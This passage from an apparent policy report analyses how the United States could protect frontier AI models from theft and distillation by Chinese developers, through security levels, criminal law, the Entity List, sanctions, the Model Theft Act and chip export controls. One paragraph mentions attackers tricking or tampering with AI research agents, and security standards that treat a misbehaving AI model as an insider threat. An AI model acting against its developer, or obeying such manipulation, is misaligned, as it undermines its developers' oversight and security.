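These objections are much stronger for SL4 and SL5 than for the lower levels. Experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 and disagreed only about details of SL3, so Congress could reasonably require frontier developers to meet SL3 and prove it to an auditor. Requiring SL5 would not be useful while some of the technology it needs does not exist. Public money and expertise would do more, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to help developers reach that level. Voluntary standards are a reasonable start for distillation, because nobody yet knows which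 defences against it work best.

### When the intruder has AI too

RAND's levels assume that only a few states can carry out the most difficult attacks. Nevo warns that AI models will make attackers with fewer resources more capable. A developer with SL3 protections may then face criminals who can do what only intelligence services could do in 2024, so protections that were once sufficient could become inadequate.

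Adding layers of defence helps less if AI makes each layer easier to breach. If an intruder has a 50% chance of getting past each layer, and the layers are independent, the chance of getting past all four layers of SL4 is about 6%. If AI raises the chance per layer to 80%, the total rises to 41%. For the eight layers of SL5, it rises from 0.4% to 17%. Real layers are rarely independent, because one stolen password or software flaw can open several of them, so the intruder's true chances would probably be higher.

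AI agents also create a new kind of insider. As developers let agents do more research, the agents need access to code and sometimes to models. An attacker who tricks or tampers with an agent gains some of that access. The SL5 standard treats a misbehaving AI model as an insider threat, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists securing model weights among the company's measures for blocking misconduct by its own models.

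Defenders gain from AI as well. Leading developers can use their newest models to test their own systems for weaknesses before open-weight models catch up. That head start helps a company that can repair its systems within weeks, but it helps much less with old hardware, careless suppliers or employees recruited by a foreign intelligence service.

Companies that rely mainly on ordinary software defences will therefore probably find theft harder to prevent. Physical limits should hold up better, because even a far more skilled intruder would need at least about 230 days to send 2 terabytes through a connection built for 100 kilobytes a second.

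## What penalties can the United States impose, and why has it held back?

The United States can prosecute people who take AI capabilities, cut their companies off from American technology, or freeze the companies' assets and forbid Americans to deal with them. As of 6 December 2026, it does not appear to have done any of this to a Chinese AI developer for distillation. Criminal law fits distillation poorly and rarely reaches people who stay in China. Export restrictions and sanctions require much less proof, so the obstacles to using them are mostly political. The Trump administration has wanted to avoid friction with Beijing, and the harshest penalties would also hurt American companies.

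### Would distillation count as a crime?

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 covers both charges that Linwei Ding faced: theft of trade secrets, and the more serious offence of stealing them to benefit a foreign government. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Model weights clearly qualify, as do unpublished training methods. A model's answers are a harder case, because the developer sells them to the public. A prosecutor would have to argue that the model's abilities are the secret and that millions of answers together reveal it. Joe Khawam, writing in Just Security, calls this a novel question.

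Trade-secret law also permits reverse engineering, studying a product to work out how its maker built it, and distillers could argue that this is all they did. But the law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to learn a secret, and a company that opens thousands of accounts under false names has misrepresented itself. Developers who sue for damages under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 face the same uncertainty, because the same definitions apply.

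The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, forbids entering a computer without authorisation or taking information from it that one is not entitled to obtain. Khawam thinks this law may fit better, since the distillers used fraudulent credentials to get past access restrictions. But in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* that someone who is entitled to obtain information does not break the law merely by having a forbidden purpose. Training a model on answers from an honestly opened account is therefore probably not hacking, even if the terms of service prohibit it, though returning under a false name after a ban looks much more like an offence.

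Copyright law gives developers the least help. American courts recognise copyright only in works with a human author, so text that a model writes on its own generally has no copyright owner. A developer can sue for breach of its terms of service, but a Chinese company that bought access from a reseller may never have accepted those terms.

Even a strong case would probably not bring anyone to trial. Khawam points out that an indictment of someone in China is hard to enforce whichever statute prosecutors use, and the five Chinese army officers charged in 2014 have never appeared in an American court. An indictment can still make foreign travel risky for the engineers and executives it names. A developer that wins a civil case can collect damages only from property within reach of a court willing to enforce the judgment. In May 2025 Benjamin Jensen of CSIS asked Congress to make it a crime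 to intentionally distil a model in violation of its terms of service. Such a law would settle whether the conduct is illegal, but defendants in China would still be just as hard to arrest.

### What would an Entity List placement do?

The Commerce Department can restrict a company without a trial or showing that the company stole anything. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides whom to add to the Entity List, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). The committee needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company threatens American national security or foreign policy interests. Khawam considers the evidence against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax sufficient and would list all three as a first step.

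According to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism'*, a listing could severely restrict Moonshot's access to American chips, software and cloud services. Khawam is less confident about the cloud services. Chinese companies have rented American computing power through intermediaries, used data centres in Southeast Asia, and physically carried training data abroad, and he argues that a listing alone would not cover these practices.

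A listed company can also move restricted work into a new subsidiary. The risk intelligence firm Kharon has documented Chinese technology companies setting up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of a listing. Commerce wrote a rule that automatically extends restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but Washington suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

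Commerce gives some companies a further designation that covers foreign goods made with American technology. This can matter because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American companies design. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* notes that a separate worldwide rule already covers the most advanced AI chips, so the designation would mainly affect weaker chips.

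Zhipu has kept developing models since Commerce listed it in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernisation through AI. It released GLM-5.4 in November 2026 and has designed a successor with roughly 3 trillion weights, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The listing may have slowed Zhipu, but the company is still one of China's leading AI developers.

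Two other lists are narrower. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list, restricts what the department can buy, while a Treasury list limits companies' access to American investors. Khawam thinks these listings would also make it harder for a developer to present itself to foreign investors and universities as purely commercial. In December 2025 some members of Congress asked the Pentagon to put DeepSeek on its list. Alibaba, which is already on that list, sued in June 2026, and in late October a federal judge blocked certain Pentagon restrictions, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*. A Chinese company with enough money and American business can therefore make the government defend a listing in court.

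### From targeted sanctions to a full freeze

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 requires the president to penalise foreign individuals and companies that knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets when the theft seriously threatens US security or the US economy. For a company, the president must choose at least five penalties from a list that includes freezing its property and restricting exports to it, but can waive them in the national interest.

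In October 2026, the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, Zhisuan, using wording nearly identical to this act's, so the act was very probably the basis for the sanctions. Ding had copied internal Google files, which are ordinary trade secrets. It is unsettled whether a model's answers also qualify as trade secrets, so Khawam would start with other powers against distillers.

The most flexible of these powers comes from IEEPA, which lets a president who has declared a national emergency block property and forbid transactions. Barack Obama used it for his April 2015 order, which preceded the agreement with Xi Jinping. As later amended, that order might already cover distillation, because it deals with computer-enabled theft for commercial advantage. Khawam would prefer a new order specifically about AI, which would send Beijing a clearer message and allow milder steps before a full freeze.

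Under such an order, the Treasury could forbid American cloud companies from renting AI training capacity to a listed developer. It could also freeze the property of the executives and engineers who ran a distillation campaign, or of the resellers that supplied the false accounts. Khawam would block the developers themselves only in the last stage, if the distillation continued. The block would automatically cover any company they owned at least half of. The government could also threaten foreign cloud companies that kept serving the developers.

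A full block would probably hurt Moonshot much more than an Entity List placement. American customers and investors would have to stop dealing with it, and foreign banks often avoid sanctioned companies to protect their own access to the dollar system. A developer that sells mainly in China and has little property abroad would lose less.

### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026 the White House science office sent its memorandum on distillation (NSTM-4) to the heads of government departments and agencies. In it, the office mainly promises shared information and better defences. On penalties, it promises only to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. Defense One (2026) noted that the memorandum names no companies.

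NSTM-4 imposed no penalties on distillers. The day after it was issued, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. Khawam sees the memorandum as an opening statement to Beijing, but accepts that disappointing American responses to earlier Chinese theft give sceptics reason to doubt that penalties will follow.

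### What would the Model Theft Act require?

Republicans Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the Model Theft Act on 15 April. A week later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. In the text as introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), section 3 defines a "model extraction attack", section 4 orders the government to investigate such attacks, and section 5 covers penalties.

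| Step | Who is responsible | Deadline after the bill becomes law |
|---|---|---|
| Assess who is attacking American models or supplying false accounts | State Department | 180 days |
| Report the findings to Congress | Commerce Department | 210 days, with yearly updates for three years |
| Publish advice on defences | Commerce Department | 210 days |
| Vote on adding attackers to the Entity List | The committee that manages the list | 210 days |
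| Publish a list of attackers | State Department | None |
| Block attackers' property under IEEPA | President | None, and optional |

Besides listing names in the assessment, officials would have to look for material help from foreign governments, estimate how many attacks took place in the previous two years, and judge the harm to the American economy and national security. Khawam particularly wants findings on how much each Chinese company relies on distillation, which the public evidence does not show.

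The Entity List provision is oddly narrow. The required vote covers only companies identified as having attacked after the assessment was complete, or as having supplied fake accounts for such attacks. This would exclude the campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026, although Commerce could still list the companies under its existing powers. If the assessment took the full 180 days, only 30 days would be left before the voting deadline. The power to block property is broader because it also covers earlier attacks. The bill does not say whether the president would first have to declare a national emergency, as IEEPA normally requires.

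The public list would name individuals and companies found to have conducted or directed an attack in the past year, and entries could stay online for up to five years. A listing itself would carry no penalty, but foreign customers and investors could see it.

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, overstates the case when it says the bill would close a loophole that lets China get around chip controls by distilling American models instead of training its own. A distiller still needs chips to pretrain its model.

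### Who decides what counts as an attack?

The bill defines extracting a model's capabilities to build or improve another model as an attack if the distiller bypasses access controls, uses false credentials, or breaks terms of service that prohibit using the model's answers for training. It sets no minimum number of questions. The Shanghai researchers who trained a model with about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 might therefore count as attackers, although they published their work.

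Michelle Lopes Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, objects that terms of service are private contracts that differ between companies, change often, and forbid plenty of harmless conduct. An American developer could in effect expose more people to federal sanctions by rewriting its terms. Maldonado would instead require both intentional account fraud and systematic extraction, and would explicitly protect academic research, security testing and open-source development.

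The definition of an "entity of concern" makes this problem worse because it covers any foreign person who conducts an attack, as well as companies based in China or Russia. A French start-up that broke an American company's terms while training a small model could qualify. Officials probably wouldn't punish it, since the sanctions are optional, but a law aimed at Chinese fraud shouldn't depend on their restraint.

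Maldonado's definition is better, but it should also cover companies that knowingly buy the proceeds of fraud. A company that buys transcripts from data vendors, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, might escape Maldonado's definition, and perhaps the bill's too, because both focus on how someone got access to the model.

The evidence behind the public list is another weak point because it would probably come largely from American AI companies, which compete with the businesses they accuse. The State Department also could not publish the American companies' confidential information without permission. Maldonado wants a public summary of the evidence for each name. Khawam is more satisfied with the bill because its unclassified report to Congress would reveal some of what agencies normally keep secret. Adding summaries to that report would take little extra work and would give a wrongly accused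 company something specific to dispute.

### Approved, but not listed

In June 2026 Reuters reported that a committee of government agencies had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025. The administration had not carried out the decision because it wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to a summary of the report in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) connects the delay with a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

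A senior State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations, and the committee acted before Anthropic published its counts of false accounts, so the case was not mainly about distillation. The delay shows that officials were willing to postpone penalties even for conduct they considered a national security risk, but it reveals little about whether they found the distillation evidence convincing.

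DeepSeek's case also exposes a gap in the Model Theft Act. The bill would require the committee to vote, but the agencies had already agreed and Commerce had not published the listing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar complaint in November about Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for smuggling chips. He said that several departments had agreed for months that it belonged on the list, "but Commerce has the pen", according to Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026). Requiring Commerce to publish approved listings by a deadline, or explain the delay to Congress, would address this problem more directly than another vote.

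### The threat to Moonshot

A month after the report on DeepSeek, and just after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the administration publicly threatened penalties. On 21 July Bessent told Fox Business that Washington would examine prominent Chinese open-weight models for signs of theft and could sanction their makers, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). The next day he wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft, as Güldoğan reported in *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft* (2026).

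That same week Michael Kratsios also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and of using such servers in Thailand. These accusations could give Commerce a reason to list Moonshot even if the department never resolved the dispute over distillation.

The administration was also trying not to alarm people who use distillation legitimately. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios wrote that distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation when developers use it to make smaller, more efficient models. Bessent also said he supported open-source AI. Neither gave a precise test for when distillation becomes theft.

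Unlike Obama's threat in 2015, Bessent's gave Moonshot and Beijing little reason to change course quickly, because he set no date and did not say how Moonshot could avoid punishment. China's commerce ministry denied the accusation and threatened countermeasures.

No American developer appears to have published comparable counts of suspicious exchanges from before and after the threat, so the threat's effect on distillation is unknown. There is better evidence that American companies' own defences have put pressure on Chinese developers. One person familiar with Zhipu told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards had helped delay its next flagship model. Those safeguards are at most deterrence by denial, and they do not depend on Washington carrying out a threat.

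### Which companies has Washington penalised?

Washington has penalised several Chinese companies involved in AI, but its stated reasons did not include distillation.

| Company | Measure | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Entity List, January 2025 | Helping to modernise China's military |
| Alibaba | Pentagon's 1260H list, which it challenged in June 2026 | Alleged support for China's military |
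| Zhisuan | State Department sanctions, October 2026 | Theft of Google's trade secrets |
| Apex, a Singapore unit of Alibaba | Entity List, November 2026 | Risk of diverting advanced chips |
| DeepSeek | None, although officials approved a listing in 2025 | Alleged support for China's military and intelligence services |

The Apex case shows that Commerce needs little proof to list a company. The department's rule cites a "significant risk" that the listed companies are or could become involved in diverting chips. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that Alibaba denies ever having diverted any. The detailed accusations against Moonshot and DeepSeek would probably meet the same standard, so weak evidence doesn't explain why they remain unlisted.

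Congress is unlikely to pass the Model Theft Act this year. Khawam had thought that leaders might attach it to the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December, House and Senate leaders had approved adding three other bills, on chips and chipmaking equipment. There was no public sign that the Model Theft Act had also been added, although the final text was still unpublished. The Act will lapse in early January 2027 if it is left out of the defence bill and does not pass separately.

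Including it would not bring quick penalties either. If Trump signed the bill on 20 December, the assessment would be due on 18 June 2027 and the Entity List vote on 18 July, about seven months after signing. Chinese models take about that long to catch up with American ones.

### What would penalties cost American companies?

Adding a developer to the Entity List would impose modest costs on American companies. Cloud companies, model-hosting sites and services that route requests between models would have to check whether their customers were listed developers or their affiliates. Just Security reports that industry groups have already complained about the burden the Model Theft Act would place on cloud providers. The companies best placed to detect distillation would therefore bear much of the cost of the rules against it.

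Blocking sanctions would reach more of the economy because so many American businesses use Chinese open-weight models. Businesses that had already downloaded the weights could probably still run them, but their lawyers might be unsure whether that was legal, especially if the model's licence required payment or a commercial agreement. Khawam recommends allowing time to wind down existing arrangements and issuing general licences, which permit specified dealings without an individual application.

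The government might also find it hard to restrict free downloads of Chinese models. IEEPA does not let a president block imports of "information or informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges relied on that exception when they stopped restrictions on TikTok. No court appears to have decided whether model weights qualify. The exception is a serious obstacle to any plan to use IEEPA to block access to Chinese models, which Trump threatened to do in July, according to DW.

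The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that 98% of customers would not think a 1% or 2% difference in knowledge was worth 10 to 20 times the price. At that ratio, a company that spent $100,000 a year on Kimi would pay $1 million to $2 million for the American alternative. Many users could pay less, since some smaller American models cost about as much as Chinese ones. Companies that have adapted a Chinese model to their own work would lose the most, because they would have to repeat that effort.

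American developers also learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines Lab said it had based most of the design of its Inkling model on DeepSeek's V3 and used material generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early stages of post-training. Critics quoted by Asia Times say this is the same conduct that Washington threatens to punish. Thinking Machines' work would not be an attack under the Model Theft Act, which protects only closed American models and applies to foreigners. DeepSeek and Moonshot had also released the weights of their models for others to use, whereas Anthropic bars Chinese companies from using Claude. But a broad ban on dealing with Moonshot could make such work riskier for American laboratories.

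These drawbacks are a good reason to start with narrow penalties. Freezing the property of a reseller that runs thousands of false accounts would affect few honest American businesses. So would sanctioning the engineers who ran a campaign, though those who never leave China may hardly notice. Listing Moonshot would hurt more, but American users could mostly keep running its published models.

Penalizing a few companies would also leave Chinese developers with much of the benefit of distillation. They learn from one another's open-weight models, so a capability that Moonshot took from Claude may spread to companies that never accessed Claude. Khawam cites research on this spread and accepts that penalties on particular companies cannot easily address it. Such penalties may still discourage future distillation campaigns, though they cannot take back what earlier ones collected.

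### Should penalties be automatic?

The Model Theft Act allows, but does not require, the president to block an attacker's property. Khawam defends this discretion because it lets a president delay sanctions, or offer to withhold them if a company changes its conduct. An automatic penalty would apply even if the finding behind it was mistaken, and it might take effect during unrelated talks with Beijing.

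The way officials used their discretion in 2025 and 2026 is the best argument against giving them so much of it. They approved a listing for DeepSeek but did not publish it, then threatened Moonshot but did not act for more than four months. Private bargaining might explain the delay, but there is no public sign that either company has promised anything in return. Chinese managers could reasonably conclude that a trade truce protects them.

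That belief raises the penalty needed to deter distillation. In the earlier illustration, a penalty above $70 million was enough to deter a distiller that saw an even chance of punishment. If the distiller expected punishment only one time in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $350 million.

Making sanctions mandatory would only partly solve this, because officials would still have to decide that a company had done something punishable. The 2022 act on intellectual property already requires the president to impose penalties, but only after the government identifies a thief, and the president can waive them. An administration that wanted to avoid a dispute could delay identifying one.

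A better compromise would let the president choose the penalty but set a deadline for the choice. Once officials had identified a distiller, the president would have, say, 60 days to impose a penalty, announce conditions for avoiding one, or explain to Congress why neither was in the national interest. The explanation could be classified to protect sensitive talks. The president could still bargain, but Congress could question a decision to do nothing.

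## Can limits on chips, computing power and model access protect the lead?

Limits on computing power probably protect part of the American lead, because they slow the training of large new models. They do much less against a thief, who can run even a very large stolen model on a few servers, and a shortage of chips gives Chinese developers another reason to copy American models. Chinese companies could also get round the limits by renting American chips abroad until Washington restricted this in November 2026. Reports since then describe delays to two Chinese flagship models, but only one is late so far, and the new rule is too recent to explain much of that delay.

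### How a chip shortage affects theft

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, argued in April 2026 that Chinese developers distil American models because they lack the chips to build equally good ones. He quoted DeepSeek's founder in *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (2026): "Our problem has never been funding, it's the embargo on high-end chips." If Moolenaar is right, Jason Matheny's comparison of the costs of stealing and building a model understates the attraction of theft, because a company that can't get enough chips at any price can't build the model at all.

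The shortage also limits what a thief can do after stealing a model. The weights of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, for example, take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to AMD, far more than a single chip can hold in its memory. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends linked systems of 64 or more AI chips for serving users efficiently, but the model can run on fewer. AMD ran it on eight of its own chips, and a user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running it on 16 of Nvidia's.

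A few servers of this kind might be enough for a small team of government hackers. A company selling access to a stolen model would need far more chips, and training a successor would take even more. So chip controls can stop a thief from building a large business on a stolen model, but they can hardly stop an intelligence service from using one. They only partly limit distillation, because a distiller can choose a student model small enough for the chips it has.

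### From buying chips to renting them

The US has been extending its controls on advanced AI chips since October 2022, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An October 2023 rule barred unlicensed shipments to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not specify whether chips in a Malaysian data centre were "for" a Chinese company that rented them. BIS had also advised that selling computing time was not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the customer.

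National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the top importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there sold computing power to Chinese companies.

The Trump administration loosened the limits on direct chip sales to China. In January 2026 it began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips there case by case, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's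 *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that such sales would help China develop better frontier models.

### The rule on overseas data centres

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the chip controls, according to BIS (2026). An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

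The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power, or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. All of a data centre's restricted customers count towards the same total, as do separate centres that operate as a single pool. This makes it hard to stay under the threshold by splitting up the work.

The rule also applies to whoever holds the chips after export. An operator that bought chips to serve European customers may need a licence to rent them to a Chinese developer later. VOA reports that operators already selling this much computing power to Chinese companies must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, and that BIS will consider each application individually. If an operator can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, the rule presumes that the exporter knew of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government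 Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). One exception covers systems that only recommend products or content to users, such as those used by online shops.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer wants them for. Before the change, such a requirement applied to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments to BIS every month. This exemption does not cover the data-centre control, so Microsoft would still need a licence if it rented more than the threshold amount to Chinese developers in Malaysia.

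WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, which is true for training a frontier model, but it is high for running a stolen one. If the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends were each as fast as an H100, they would together use about a twelfth of the allowance. A Chinese customer could therefore rent enough computing power to run a model like K3 without triggering the data-centre control, as long as other Chinese customers had left enough of the allowance unused.

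The rule also formally scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the system included a control on exporting the weights of the most advanced models. Losing that control probably makes little difference to theft, because thieves wouldn't apply for a licence anyway, although it might have given prosecutors an extra charge.

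### Doubts about the rule and bills to strengthen it

It is unclear whether BIS had the legal power to issue all of the new rule. The agency had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over remote access to controlled technology. WilmerHale reads that request as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but the Senate has not.

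BIS now says that it can regulate rented computing power and has partly done so since 2023. It says "for an entity" always covered chips in a data centre where a Chinese company used more than half the computing power, and it invites companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about these past arrangements contestable. If a court found that BIS had exceeded its powers, Chinese developers could go back to renting. The bill would therefore still be useful, even though the rule already does much of what the bill was meant to allow.

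Two other bills would go further. The latest version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving Chinese companies remote access to them, so that no administration could relax the rule on its own. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers circulated provisions from both for the annual defence bill. Like the Model Theft Act, all three bills will lapse in January unless Congress includes them in the defence bill or passes them separately.

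### Hair dryers and fake servers

In March 2026 the Justice Department announced a $2.5 billion chip-smuggling case, which Moolenaar said would be the largest export control violation in American history. According to Moolenaar, the case involved Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and an alleged accomplice. They allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number labels onto fake server boxes and built fake AI servers so that American officials would think the chips were still in Southeast Asia. Moolenaar said the chips had already gone to China.

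If the allegations are true, the trick worked because inspectors relied on labels and appearances. That is a good argument for the Chip Security Act, since a chip's location is harder to fake when the chip can report it. Nvidia has already said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips.

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. Moolenaar cites estimates from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand, too wide a range to show whether enforcement is improving. Even the top of that range is probably below the 880,000 chips that Commerce approved for lawful sale. To keep chips scarce in China, the government therefore has to be at least as careful with licences as with customs inspections.

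The November rule may also make smuggling more attractive. Chinese companies had less reason to pay smugglers while they could rent chips abroad, apparently within the law. As renting becomes harder, smuggled chips become more valuable, and so do American models that are already trained.

### What did listing Megaspeed change?

Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of smuggling chips, runs data centres and was a major Nvidia customer. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that Commerce agents investigated the company for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Less than a month earlier, the *Times* had reported that American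 intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive a Chinese intelligence asset.

The worldwide rule on advanced chips applies to Megaspeed regardless of the listing, and Tom's Hardware points out that officials will now refuse the company's licence applications by default. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden White House, argues that the listing will have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy Nvidia's AI chips, because the Commerce Department left out the extra designation for foreign-made goods. Because the worldwide rule already covers advanced chips, his argument holds only for weaker chips and some networking equipment.

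The listing also does not take away the chips Megaspeed already has. The Malaysian government may have more influence over those chips. Its trade ministry said it would advise all data centre operators in the country not to provide space, infrastructure or services to the seven companies.

### Withholding the models themselves

In June 2026 the Commerce Department tried to control access to American models directly by ordering Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Companies and government bodies in allied countries lost access without warning, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Anthropic restored access on 1 July after the government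 lifted the restrictions.

The order was badly suited to stopping distillation. Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese-owned companies, and the distillers it caught had used false or resold accounts. A reseller that lies about its identity can evade a licence requirement by claiming to be American, while an honest customer in London is stopped.

One doubt about the White House's accusation over Kimi K3 is that Moonshot had too little time to distil Fable after 1 July. The episode also weakens that doubt, because some users had access to Fable before Anthropic suspended it. Moonshot might therefore have collected answers from Fable in June, before the suspension, although there is no public evidence that it did.

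Since July each American developer has again decided for itself whom to serve, with inconsistent results. The Atlantic Council cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, but being listed did not make the sales illegal. Google says it allows such use in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation. OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it believes it can enforce its protections, and in June it cut off users linked to Alibaba over suspected distillation.

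Under this arrangement, a distiller can use whichever American developer has the loosest policy. The Atlantic Council compares this to the spyware trade, where companies set up subsidiaries in new countries to escape export controls. It recommends checking who owns every reseller and business customer, which would be slower than blocking a list of names but harder to evade. Even a simple rule that treated the Singapore subsidiaries like their parent companies would close the gap, as the November rule now does for computing power.

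### Why are the next Chinese models late?

Zhipu (Z.ai) planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed that date. According to The Business Times, people familiar with Zhipu and Moonshot told Reuters that both companies were having trouble because American developers have become better at blocking distillation and the new rule threatens the supply of rented chips.

| | GLM-5.5 (Zhipu) | Kimi K4 (Moonshot) |
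|---|---|---|
| Expected date | November 2026 | Around January 2027, at Moonshot's usual six-month interval |
| Latest estimate | First quarter of 2027 or later | Around the middle of 2027 |
| Reported effect of distillation defences | Partly responsible for the delay so far | Have slowed development |
| Reported effect of lost computing power | Could cause further delay | Could double the interval if Moonshot loses all overseas access |

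The rule can explain little of the delay so far, because it took effect 19 days into the month in which Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, and operators with existing Chinese customers have until February to get licences. Its effects are mostly still to come, though some have begun. Moonshot reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre and is looking for capacity in Europe. According to the *Financial Times*, Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries.

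Kyle Chan offers another way to tell the causes apart. Chan told VOA that defences against distillation mainly affect post-training, and therefore the updates that developers release between flagships. Less rented computing power would mainly hurt the huge pretraining runs behind the flagships. In late November Zhipu released an update, GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights, while its flagship, with roughly 3 trillion, was late. On Chan's reasoning, this looks more like a shortage of computing power than a shortage of answers from American models. China's general chip shortage, which is much older than the November rule, may have contributed more to the delay than Reuters' source suggested. Zhipu may also have found a model four times as large difficult to train.

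The case that Kimi K4 is late is weaker still. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. If K4 came out in mid-2027, it would follow K3 by about a year, the same gap as between K2 and K3, and Moonshot had an intermediate version, K3.1 Pro, on the market in November. Moonshot may well have hoped to go faster, but the release dates alone would not show a slowdown. The 12-month estimate is also based on the assumption that Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power, which is not certain while BIS can still grant licences.

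The reports have other weaknesses. The claim about defences at each company comes from a single anonymous person. Engineers who miss a deadline may prefer to blame Washington, and neither company answered Reuters' questions. The best evidence that the defences work is that Moonshot, according to the same report, began distilling models from Google and Meta as answers from Anthropic and OpenAI became harder to get. So the defences made distillation harder for Moonshot, but they also pushed some of it towards other American companies.

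Comparing developers in 2027 won't easily settle the question, because both pressures affect the same two companies most. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than others on overseas data centres, and they also have the largest counts in Anthropic's September disclosure. The kind of release that is delayed would be more informative. If updates keep arriving but new flagships don't, the shortage of chips is probably the main cause.

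### Do the controls help China build its own chips?

The strongest objection to the controls is that they sacrifice long-term influence for a short-term advantage. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and leading American models to widen at first, but he thinks switching to domestic chips could make China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems around its Ascend chips, and Moonshot now plans to approach Chinese chipmakers too. Each developer that adapts its software to Chinese chips expands the market for them and reduces the leverage Washington has from restricting chip supplies.

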